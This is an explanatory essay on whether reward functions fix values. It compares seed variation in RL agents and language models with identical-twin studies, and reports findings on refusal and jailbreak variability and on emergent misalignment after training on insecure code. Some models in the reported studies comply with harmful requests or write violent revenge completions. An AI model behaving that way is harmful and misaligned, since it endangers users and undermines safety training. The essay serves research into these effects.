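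The seed determined the training mazes as well as the starting weights, so the agents had the same reward function but trained in different mazes. Their experiences also differed because an agent's moves determine what it encounters next, whereas an ordinary classifier receives the same examples whatever it has learned. If an agent happens to reach its first few lines by following the brightest spot in the green grid, it will repeat that behaviour, and later rewards will strengthen it. Early chance differences can grow in this way, much as in the feedback loops that shard theory describes. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare agents that learn from their own moves with agents that all receive the same recorded experience.

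### The order of rewards

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's history affects its goals. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in a maze. Most learned to find one object and then a second. The researchers then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each, and found that its choices were fairly coherent. A ranking of the objects based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

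Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second reward had nothing to do with them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent attaches a value to each colour and shape, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum is high enough. If w stands for the values, φ for the goal's features (1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others) and v for the required sum, a simplified version of their formula is

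w<sub>new</sub> = w + φ(v − φ·w)/(φ·φ)

Suppose v is 1 and an agent starts with no values. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, the agent already values red at 0.5, so training raises red and ring by only 0.25 each. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. An agent that learns the same two goals in the opposite order ends with 0.5 for ring and 0.25 for cross. Both agents received the same two rewards, but if each had to choose between a black cross and a black ring, the first would go to the cross and the second to the ring.

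Brown and Young conclude that the values of such agents are path dependent, but their results also show that the dependence is predictable. Their full model has only 57 adjustable numbers, and it predicted the preferences of 298 agents well. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their experiment does not show how much random variation adds to the effect of training history. Their agents also relied on shape more than colour, the opposite of the original yellow-gem result. Which feature matters more seems to depend on details of the agent and the maze.

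More varied training removes much of the ambiguity. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find a coin anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. A grey charging pad would resolve the ambiguity in the robots' goal in the same way, without changing the reward function.

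### Refusals in 150 language models

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the random choices in each stage affect what a model refuses. They started with 75 models, each with 1 billion weights, that another team had pre-trained on 25 different selections of text, with three seeds for each selection. They gave every model the same safety training twice, using two seeds for the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

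Each model then responded to each of the same 3,212 harmful requests 20 times. An automatic judge recorded whether the model refused, and the model's profile was its refusal rate on each request. The researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models and used Spearman's correction to remove the noise from having only 20 responses per request.

The last column of the results table is calculated with the √(1 − r) rule from twin research, after all the profiles were put on the same scale.

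| What the two models share | Correlation | Typical difference, compared with unrelated profiles |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run | 0.984 | 13% |
| The pre-training seed, but not the run (one recipe only) | 0.844 | 39% |
| The data recipe only | 0.811 | 43% |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 | 47% |

Models from the same pre-training run, which Chang and colleagues call "MZ twins" after monozygotic twins, refused nearly the same requests. Models from different runs on the same data differed much more, and changing the data as well made little further difference. These three comparisons ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the researchers also tested smaller models. The gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe was somewhat larger at 150 million weights (0.204) and 300 million (0.211) than at 1 billion (0.171).

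A correlation of 0.811 may make separate runs look more alike than they are. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, so even unrelated models will have similar profiles. The researchers could estimate this general difficulty and remove its effect for 1,212 of the requests. The gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Using a profile from one post-training seed, the researchers could then identify the matching pre-training run among all 75 every time. The same method identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 attempts, compared with about 2 expected from guessing.

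The judge could have exaggerated the effect, since it often missed refusals. It found that the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but the researchers lowered the estimate to 28% after an audit. They also labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. Models that shared a run were still more alike, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's. The gap also remained when they replaced the safety data with examples from other public collections.

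### When the seed stays the same

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed, so both repeats had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order as the original. The refusal profiles of the new and old models correlated at 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a run. The new models should have matched the old ones more closely if the seed worked like a genome.

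These runs differed only in hardware, software and the rounding errors of graphics processors. The two repeats used the same machines but matched each other only about as well as they matched the original, so changing the hardware and software had no detectable effect. Rounding alone therefore seems enough to give a model a different pattern of refusals, which fits the butterfly-effect experiments.

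The researchers also trained models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. Sharing either one alone did not make the models' refusals detectably more alike. Going through the same pre-training run, including all its chance events, makes two of these models alike.

Post-training seeds mattered much less than pre-training seeds, probably because both copies began post-training from a network that had already converged on one solution. This pattern isn't a general rule. In earlier work on BERT that Chang and colleagues cite, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on ordinary language tasks than changing the pre-training seed.

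### How often and which ones

The data recipe had more influence on how often a model refused than on which requests it refused. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in the overall refusal rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pre-training run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide, so it is unclear which source matters most, but chance differences between pre-training runs and between post-training seeds together account for about half of the variation. A developer who compared two recipes by training one model on each would rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time.

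The overall rate at which models comply with harmful requests also varies when researchers change only the seed of later training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) took two finished models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained them further on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They used five seeds for each combination of model and data. The models complied with more harmful requests afterwards in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap is measurement error, because even a single model's score changed between tests.

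Refusals are an imperfect measure of values. A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, so a difference in refusals between two runs may reflect skill rather than values. The models in Chang and colleagues' study learned to refuse from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning. The study shows that the same training objective can produce different patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't test a reward function the way the maze experiments do.

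### Political opinions and biases

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did include reinforcement learning. They used American survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another, and trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on different mixtures of the two. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how often its answers matched the Democrats'. The models generally exaggerated the majority view in their training data. For example, one trained on 60% Democratic answers scored 0.72.

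This pattern appeared with all three seeds the researchers tried. For a given model and training method, the typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Even at the top of that range, two runs would typically differ by only about 0.11. The runs being compared all started from the same pre-trained model, so the result resembles the high agreement that Chang and colleagues found between models that shared a run. The score is an average over many questions, so two models with the same score could still disagree on particular questions.

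Reinforcement learning tended to make the outcome depend more on the seed. On two of the three models, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.064 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. On the third model there was almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model generates its own answers during reinforcement learning, so different seeds lead to different answers and different rewards. The figures are rough because they come from only three seeds, but they fit the idea that chance differences compound when a learner produces its own experience.

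The starting point mattered more than the seed. The researchers gave eleven copies of one model political leanings ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained them further on new mixtures. When this training used example answers, every copy could return to an even balance. When it used pairs of answers, a balanced mixture left each copy close to its original leaning. When it included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance for some copies.

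A reward can fail to change a preference because the learner rarely tries the alternative, just as Carol never comes to crave cocaine because she never tries it. This is incomplete exploration. The method Liu and colleagues used draws several answers to a question and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time and the method draws eight answers. In 92% of groups (0.99<sup>8</sup>), all eight answers will be Republican and earn the same reward, so the method has nothing to strengthen. The model would therefore learn to give the Democratic answer very slowly, even if that answer earned a higher reward.

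Errors in reasoning also seem to depend heavily on a model's pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested two models, with 7 and 11 billion weights, for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The biases varied a little across three fine-tuning seeds, slightly more than abilities such as factual knowledge did. The researchers then swapped the two models' fine-tuning data and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

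Itzhak and colleagues attribute the cognitive biases mainly to pre-training, but they had only one pre-training run of each model, so they can't separate the effect of the data from chance differences between runs. Chang and colleagues could separate the two for refusals, and found that the run mattered more than the data. Nobody knows whether this also holds for cognitive biases, and the gender-bias tests on the PolyPythias models were probably too unreliable to help answer the question.

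### Misbehaviour that appears with one seed

A model that learns a narrow bad habit sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the standard way to produce it is to train a model to write code with security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried this on 12 openly available models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about being betrayed by a trusted person. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on flawed code described taking revenge with a gun.

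Another language model scored how well aligned the completions were, from 0 to 10. The table covers the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed. It shows how many points lower each model scored when trained on flawed code than when trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
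| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Of the twelve models, two became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. These counts may make the outcome look more random than it is, because some of the disagreement between seeds reflects noisy measurement. Llama's first seed had almost the same effect as Qwen3-235B's (0.99 and 1.02), but only Qwen3-235B's effect was significant. It is fairer to say that the size of the effect varied between seeds, by a factor of about two or three in the models that became misaligned with only one.

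The seed also affected when the misbehaviour began. Training lasted 40 steps, and Qwen3-235B's last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 20 would therefore have produced an aligned model with the first seed and a misaligned one with the second. In most cases, the models had nearly mastered the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared, so their progress on the task would have given no warning.

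Other evidence suggests that chance has a limited effect during this kind of training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a search across learning schedules found no strong examples of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. The models' internal activity before the narrow training also helped predict their behavior after it. As with refusals and political leanings, much of the outcome seems to depend on the model's state before the final stage.

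The tests add uncertainty. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two training runs with the same score on a single scale may therefore behave differently.

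### Evidence that large models converge

*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that models come to share values. The researchers asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar values, even across model families. The models' views on American policies also clustered closely. The researchers suspect the similarity comes from pre-training on largely the same text.

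These models differed in their seeds as well as in their data and design. If they still agreed closely, chance in training can't have had a very large effect on these preferences. The comparison is therefore some evidence about seeds, although no two models were repeated runs of the same training.

However, part of the convergence could come from better measurement. The same research found that larger models made more consistent choices, and inconsistent answers lower a correlation. If the true preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8 and each model's measured values have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a reliability of 0.9, it will be 0.72. Larger models would then seem to converge even though their true preferences were no more alike. Agreement on outcomes that almost everyone would choose can also hide disagreement on the rest, as general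 difficulty did in the refusal profiles.

Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context changes how a model ranks countries. Models that agree on a question asked without context might therefore disagree in deployment, or vice versa.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds converged late in training, but this finding concerned only next-word predictions in models with at most 410 million weights. Chang and colleagues' models were more than twice that size and still refused different requests.

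A decisive test would be to pre-train a large model from scratch several times and compare the values of the finished copies. The main obstacle is the computing time required. According to Chang and colleagues, each of the ten unreleased runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger.

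## How far a pair of twins resembles a pair of training runs

Pre-training a large model many times to compare the copies' values is expensive, while millions of pairs of identical twins already exist. Someone might therefore hope to learn from twins whether a reward function determines values. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Identical twins have the same genome.
2. A person's genome fixes that person's reward function.
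3. Identical twins often differ in their values.
4. Therefore, a reward function does not fix a learner's values.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that twins have the same reward function. If twins still differ in their values, then two learners with the same reward function can have different values. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or argue that the conclusion means less than it appears to.

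Premise 1 is close enough to the truth, because identical twins differ by about five early mutations on average, and that few mutations will rarely affect how a brain assigns reward. The other two premises are less certain.

### Whether twins share a reward function

Genes guide the growth of the brain's reward circuits, but that growth is partly random. Genetically identical fruit flies develop differently wired visual systems, and the wiring changes how they walk. If reward circuits vary in the same way, one twin may enjoy approval slightly more than the other from birth. Experience may add to the difference. Social contact seems to have altered the dopamine systems of the mice in Souris City.

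This variation would have to be large compared with the differences between strangers to explain all of the twins' differences in values. Suppose one feature of the reward function, such as how pleasant approval feels, completely determined a person's score on some attitude. Twins would then correlate as closely on that feature as on the attitude. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.625 after correcting for measurement error, so the typical gap between twins' rewards would be 61% of the gap between strangers' rewards. The typical gap between twins' heights is only 22% of the gap between strangers' heights.

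This is less far-fetched if even strangers have very similar reward functions. Suppose people score 100 on average for how pleasant they find approval, with genetic differences contributing a variance of 5 and developmental noise a variance of 3. Identical twins' scores would then correlate at 5/8 = 0.625, even though noise typically moves a person's score by only about 1.7 points (√3).

But differences of two or three points in 100 would then have to account for the difference between believers and atheists. The reward function would determine a person's values in principle, but only if it were specified more precisely than a genome specifies it. That would be little help to an engineer who wanted to produce particular values by choosing a reward function.

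### What else a shared genome brings

The resemblance between identical twins is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that reward has a large influence on values. Twins share a reward function and are more alike than strangers, but their shared genome affects much more than reward.

Looks are one example, like the height of the tall twins whom coaches pick for basketball. Strangers may be kind to two unusually pretty sisters, and both may come to trust people, even if neither was born especially trusting.

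In *Multi-scale modeling of gene-behavior associations in an artificial neural network model*, the psychologists Thomas, Forrester and Ronald used populations of small neural networks to simulate how genes might influence behaviour, including learning ability. A related paper, *A neurocomputational model of developmental trajectories of gifted children*, describes an artificial genome that controls 16 settings of a network, enough for more than 2 trillion different individuals. Many artificial genes each have a small effect on these settings. To simulate identical twins, researchers give two networks the same artificial genome. For fraternal twins, they use genomes that share half their genes on average.

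*The Genetic Origin of Uneven Cognitive Profiles in Heritable Neurodevelopmental Conditions* (2026) varied only three settings in its neural networks: the number of units, the noise in their signals and their learning speed. The networks had to learn five kinds of problem, such as sorting items into categories and memorising arbitrary pairs. None of the three settings is a reward, yet they affect how well each network learns. People may differ in similar ways. If twins both learn to read early and easily, they may both come to love books, choose bookish friends and pick up those friends' politics.

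A twin correlation combines any effect of a shared reward function with the effects of ability, temperament and looks, so it can't show how much of the resemblance comes from reward.

### Same reward, different lives

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be limited, because twins have different experiences. Let R be a person's reward function, X the person's experiences and N the chance events in that person's brain. If values V depend on all three, then for a pair of twins

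V<sub>1</sub> = f(R, X<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>1</sub>)

V<sub>2</sub> = f(R, X<sub>2</sub>, N<sub>2</sub>)

A difference between V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> shows that R alone does not determine values, but R and X together still could. This is close to the view of Byrnes, who thinks Mandela's twin would have had quite different goals after a life in the Amazon. The twin argument refutes only the claim that a reward function produces the same values regardless of the learner's experiences, which few people believe.

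The combined claim is hard to test on people, partly because it is unclear what counts as experience. If X includes every thought a person has ever had, R and X will almost trivially determine that person's values. The claim is more interesting if X covers only surroundings that another person could observe or arrange, such as a home, a school and a circle of friends. Twins raised together share many of these and still differ, but each has some friends, teachers and illnesses the other does not.

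To refute the combined claim, researchers need learners with the same reward and experiences. The maze agents do not quite qualify, because each agent's seed and moves affected what it saw. The nearest case is the pre-training run that Chang and colleagues repeated with its original seed. The resulting models refused different requests. They learned from a loss rather than a reward, but the result shows that the same objective and experience can produce different behaviour.

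### The problem of scale

Premise 3 depends on what counts as a large difference. A twin correlation compares twins with strangers, who already share most of their basic drives.

Natural selection makes this problem worse. *The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter* points out that traits under strong selection often have low heritability, because selection leaves little genetic variation in them. By contrast, mobile phone use, which is too recent for evolution to have shaped, is significantly heritable. If selection has also made people's deepest drives very similar, twin studies will detect genetic influence mainly on values that matter less to survival.

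A numerical example shows how two measures of the same twins can give very different impressions. Suppose that people rate 1,000 outcomes from −10 (terrible) to 10 (wonderful). The average rating varies greatly from one outcome to another, because a burn is much worse than a dull film. Let the variance of these averages be B = 24. People also differ around the average for each outcome, with a variance of W = 1. If r is the correlation between twins on a single outcome, their whole lists of ratings will correlate at

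(B + rW)/(B + W)

For strangers, r is 0 and the lists correlate at 24/25 = 0.96. For identical twins with r = 0.5, the lists correlate at 24.5/25 = 0.98. On a scale that covers 20 points, twins typically differ by 1 point on one outcome and strangers by 1.4.

These twins want nearly the same things, even though they correlate at only 0.5 on each outcome. Which figure matters depends on the question. A political party predicting one twin's vote from the other's needs the 0.5 correlation. Someone asking whether a reward function reliably produces a learner that dislikes cruelty should care more about the 0.98 and how rare the exceptions are.

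The close agreement in this example doesn't prove that reward caused it. People also share a physical world in which fire burns and food runs out, and most twin studies take place within one country, where everyone hears much the same moral language. An influence that affects everyone equally shifts the average without changing the correlation between twins. Twin studies therefore can't separate the effects of a shared reward function from those of a shared world, because everyone in the sample has both.

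One reader of Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* made a similar complaint, agreeing that genes largely determine human values but arguing that heritability is the wrong statistic to show it. The reader had no better statistic ready when asked for one. A better measure would probably have to compare humans with learners whose reward functions are very different, such as other animals or artificial agents.

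### Whether attitude surveys measure values

Most of the evidence for premise 3 comes from questionnaires about topics such as the death penalty, immigration and school prayer. These measure attitudes, which depend on beliefs about facts as well as on values. Two sisters who both want fewer murders may give opposite answers about the death penalty because only one of them believes that executions deter murderers.

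Surveys also concentrate on disputed topics. If everyone agrees that torturing children is wrong, the answers do not vary and researchers can't calculate a correlation between twins. The published correlations therefore come mostly from the small part of morality on which people disagree.

Both problems make twins' values look more different than they are, but surveys can also hide differences. Two brothers may both strongly agree that family comes first, while one nurses their father and the other never visits him. Agreeing with a statement doesn't require giving anything up, so it shows what people stably pursue less clearly than a choice between two things they want.

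Identical twins also differed on Schwartz's abstract goals and on the Minnesota questions about living by one's religion, which are closer to values than policy opinions are. The differences between twins are therefore unlikely to be entirely disagreements about facts. These are still self-reports, and a study that recorded how twins spend their money and free time would be more convincing.

The maze experiments are better than the research on people in this respect, because an agent that can reach either of two objects has to give one up, and researchers can offer it the same choice hundreds of times.

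### Comparing twins with training runs

The table compares identical twins with two kinds of related networks. The middle column describes networks trained from scratch on the same data with different seeds. The last column describes copies of one pre-trained model that go through the final stage of training separately.

| | Identical twins raised together | Runs with different seeds | Copies of one pre-trained model |
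|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Same genome, but fine wiring that differs by chance | Same design, but different random weights | Same trained weights |
| Learning rule | Nearly the same, so far as genes control it | Same | Same |
| Reward or loss | Probably similar, but nobody can measure it | Same rule | Same rule |
| Data | Same home, but partly different friends, teachers and events | Same examples, except for agents that produce their own experience | Same examples, with the same exception |
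| Order of experience | Different | Usually different | Same until the final stage, then usually different |
| Source of noise | Growth of the brain and body, and chance events in life | The seed and rounding errors | The seed of the final stage and rounding errors |

Chang and colleagues call the copies in the last column "MZ twins", which is a little misleading. A human embryo splits within days of fertilisation, before there is a brain, whereas these copies separate after almost all of their learning. They are more like two copies of one adult, each taking a different short course.

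Runs with different seeds are closer to human twins because they share a design but start with different connections, as twins' brains probably do. Similarly, one setting in the artificial genome from the work on gifted children is the range from which a network's starting weights come, not the weights themselves.

The largest remaining difference is in experience. Twins choose many of their own experiences, while a network that learns to predict text receives the same text whatever it has learned so far. Networks trained by reinforcement learning are more like people in this respect. Unlike separate training runs, twins also influence each other. They may talk each other into the same opinions, or take opposite sides because they are tired of being mistaken for one another.

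Networks also usually stop learning when training ends, whereas people keep learning for decades. If Byrnes is right that people gradually settle into habits that suit their reward function, twins have far longer to become alike than most networks do. But extra time would not always make a pair more alike, as the example of the robots that learned from green charging pads shows.

It is harder to say whether the starting differences are comparable in size. Two networks with different seeds begin with unrelated weights, while genes give twins' brains the same overall plan. But even a tiny difference in wiring could matter if brains were as sensitive to their starting state as the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues studied. The evidence from flies shows that differences in wiring can matter, but it does not show that brains are that sensitive.

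### Networks matched to individual people

Some researchers think the differences between networks trained with different seeds resemble those between people closely enough to be useful in psychology. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) used methods from brain research to compare networks that differed only in their starting weights. They wrote that each network, like each brain, has its own pattern of connections and its own way of representing visual input.

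*A neural network walks into a lab (2020)* proposed using such networks to model differences between people. It suggested varying a network's starting weights, the amount and order of its experience, its learning schedule, its design and its cost function. Varying the cost function, for example by giving more or less weight to exploration, would amount to giving simulated people different reward functions. Changing the seed doesn't change the reward function, so it can imitate only the other ways people differ.

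*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* tested the idea on data from 60 people who had identified digits. For each of three network designs, the researchers trained 60 networks that differed only in their starting weights. They compared each network with each person on accuracy, confidence and response time.

Some networks consistently matched particular people better than other networks did. A network that resembled a person on one of the three measures also tended to resemble that person on the other two. The researchers used these matches to better predict how individual people would respond.

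With 60 networks to choose from, each person will have a closest match even if the resemblance is due to chance. The improved predictions are some evidence that it isn't. The agreement between measures is weaker evidence, because the measures are related. Someone who finds a smudged 7 confusing will probably be slow, unsure and wrong about it, so a network that matches the person's errors is likely to match their speed and confidence as well.

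In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025) used data from three tasks, in which 36 people sorted objects into 16 categories, 60 identified eight different digits and 20 judged which way a striped pattern tilted. For each task, the researchers trained as many networks of each design as there were people, and all the networks reached similar overall accuracy. On new images, the average correlation between two networks' responses ranged from 0.203 to 0.836, depending on the behaviour measured. Some networks were reliably more accurate than others or consistently favoured certain answers, as some people do.

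These results show that random starting weights can produce variation that looks human, but not that people differ for the same reason, because the people also had different genes, eyesight and schooling. Testing identical twins could help separate these causes. If a network that matched one twin usually matched the other as well, the effect of its starting weights would resemble the effect of something the twins share, such as their genes or upbringing. If it matched only one, it would be a better model of the random differences within a pair. Even then, the tasks measure perception, and two people who misread the same digits may have different values.

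### Simulated twins with the same rule

Other researchers have simulated twins that share an identical innate rule but develop unpredictably. The idea goes back to *A third source of developmental differences*, in which Molenaar, Boomsma and Dolan proposed that development itself can produce differences, in addition to genes and environment, because it involves processes whose effects are not proportional to their causes. Twin studies of people count these differences as part of the environment that twins do not share.

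In *Additional aspects of third source variation for the genetic analysis*, Molenaar and Raijmakers (1999) used a simple equation in which a trait x changes from one moment to the next:

x<sub>new</sub> = kx(1 − x)

Here k is a fixed number that each person inherits. If k is 2.5, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6, so twins with the same k become alike wherever they begin. If k is 3.8, the process is chaotic. Twins who start at 0.400 and 0.401 are still close after five steps, at 0.915 and 0.909, but after ten steps they are at 0.391 and 0.236, and after twelve at 0.328 and 0.821.

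The researchers simulated 100 identical and 100 fraternal pairs with an average k of 3.8. Genes completely determined k and almost completely determined the starting value of x (heritability 0.999999). Identical twins therefore started out very similar, but by step 50 the estimated heritability of x had fallen to 0.12, and after step 100 it was close to zero. Anyone running an ordinary twin study at that point would have concluded that genes had no influence on the trait, even though genes had fixed the rule that produced it.

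Twins who looked unrelated at every moment were still following the same rule, and this was detectable from their histories. Molenaar and Raijmakers estimated k for each simulated person from the way x changed over the last 100 steps. The heritability of these estimates was 1.0.

If k stands for a reward function, the simulation describes a world in which premises 1 to 3 are true and yet both twins have the same reward function throughout their lives. Comparing the twins' values on one day would reveal nothing about that function. Researchers would need long records of how each twin's choices changed, which surveys that question people once or twice do not provide.

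Real development is probably not this chaotic. Eaves, Kirk and colleagues ran similar simulations in *Some implications of chaos theory for the genetic analysis of human development* and found that high starting correlations fell more slowly than moderate ones. If development worked this way, fraternal twins would for a time be almost uncorrelated while identical twins were still very similar. This pattern is uncommon in real data. In the Virginia survey, for example, the average correlation for political attitudes was 0.31 for fraternal twins and 0.47 for identical twins.

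Molenaar and Raijmakers replied that the pattern might be brief, since chaos eventually removes both correlations. But in real surveys neither correlation disappears, even among people in late middle age. Recovering k from individual histories does not explain why ordinary twin studies of adults still find substantial heritability. They may find it because a questionnaire about general anxiety or conservatism summarises many moments of a person's life, so it measures something more like k, while a particular fear or opinion is more like x on a given day. The simulations were single runs, as Molenaar and Raijmakers acknowledge, so their exact figures may not be typical.

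*Nonlinear epigenetic variance (2010)* describes a more realistic model, in which simulated identical and fraternal twins grew networks of nerve cells. When the researchers analysed the results as in an ordinary twin study, the variation from unpredictable development appeared as non-shared environment (E). The shares of variation attributed to genes and to E rose over time, while the share attributed to the common home fell, as often happens in real twin studies. Training runs with different seeds may therefore be a fair model of part of E, but they leave out the outside events that E also covers.

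### Correlations on the same scale

The correlations between refusal profiles in Chang and colleagues' study are not comparable to a twin correlation of 0.5. A twin correlation uses one score per person from many pairs of twins, while each correlation between refusal profiles uses thousands of scores from a single pair of models, like the two lists of 1,000 ratings in the example above.

The overall refusal rate gives a fairer comparison because each model has just one. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in this rate and the pre-training run for 32%. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.49 for models that share a recipe and 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81 for models that share a pre-training run.

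A similar conversion is possible for the pattern of refusals. In the ratings example, strangers' lists correlated at 0.96 and twins' lists at 0.98, and the twin correlation for a single outcome was (0.98 − 0.96)/(1 − 0.96) = 0.5. For the refusal profiles, the models that shared neither a run nor a recipe take the place of strangers, and their profiles correlated at 0.779. The same calculation then gives an average correlation per request of

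(0.811 − 0.779)/(1 − 0.779) = 0.14

for models that share a recipe, and (0.984 − 0.779)/(1 − 0.779) = 0.93 for models that share a run. These are approximate figures, and they ignore differences in how often each model refuses overall.

The results also depend on how the researchers measured refusal. The table's refusal-rate figures are sums of Chang and colleagues' variance shares.

| Measure | Models that share a recipe | Models that share a run |
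|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful requests, main judge | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Refusal rate, harmful requests, second judge | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Refusal rate, harmful requests, only answers on which the judges agree | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Refusal rate, harmless requests | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Which harmful requests a model refuses | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Models that share a run are much alike by every measure. Their correlation is 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.89. The correlation for models that share a recipe is far less certain, with a main estimate of 0.49 and a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.70.

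Much of this uncertainty comes from having only 25 recipes, one of which is unusual. It used only the top 3% of documents as ranked by an automatic filter, and its models failed to refuse 66% of harmful requests, according to the main judge. The other recipes averaged between 46% and 58%. The unusual recipe alone accounts for half of the variance in the recipes' averages. Before correcting for the judge's errors, the correlations were 0.51 for a shared recipe and 0.82 for a shared run. Without the unusual recipe, and with everything else unchanged, they would fall to about 0.28 and 0.73.

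On the other hand, the choice of recipes probably lowered the correlation, because 22 of the 25 are versions or mixtures of just three collections of text. If some recipes had contained only legal documents or only children's stories, models trained on different recipes would probably have been less alike, and sharing a recipe would then have produced a higher correlation.

The main figure of 0.49 is very close to the average of 0.47 for identical twins' political attitudes in Virginia, but the match is a coincidence because the two numbers reflect different kinds of sharing. Identical twins share a genome that most other people in the sample do not have. All 150 models had the same design and training objective, so neither could make one pair more alike than another, and the 0.49 reflects only shared data.

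If half the models had learned from a different objective, the figures would change even if chance affected each run exactly as before. Suppose the different objectives doubled the total variance in refusal rates from 100 units to 200. Models that shared both an objective and a recipe would then have 149 of the 200 units in common instead of 49 of the 100, so their correlation would rise from 0.49 to about 0.75. For models that also shared a run, the correlation would rise from 0.81 to about 0.9.
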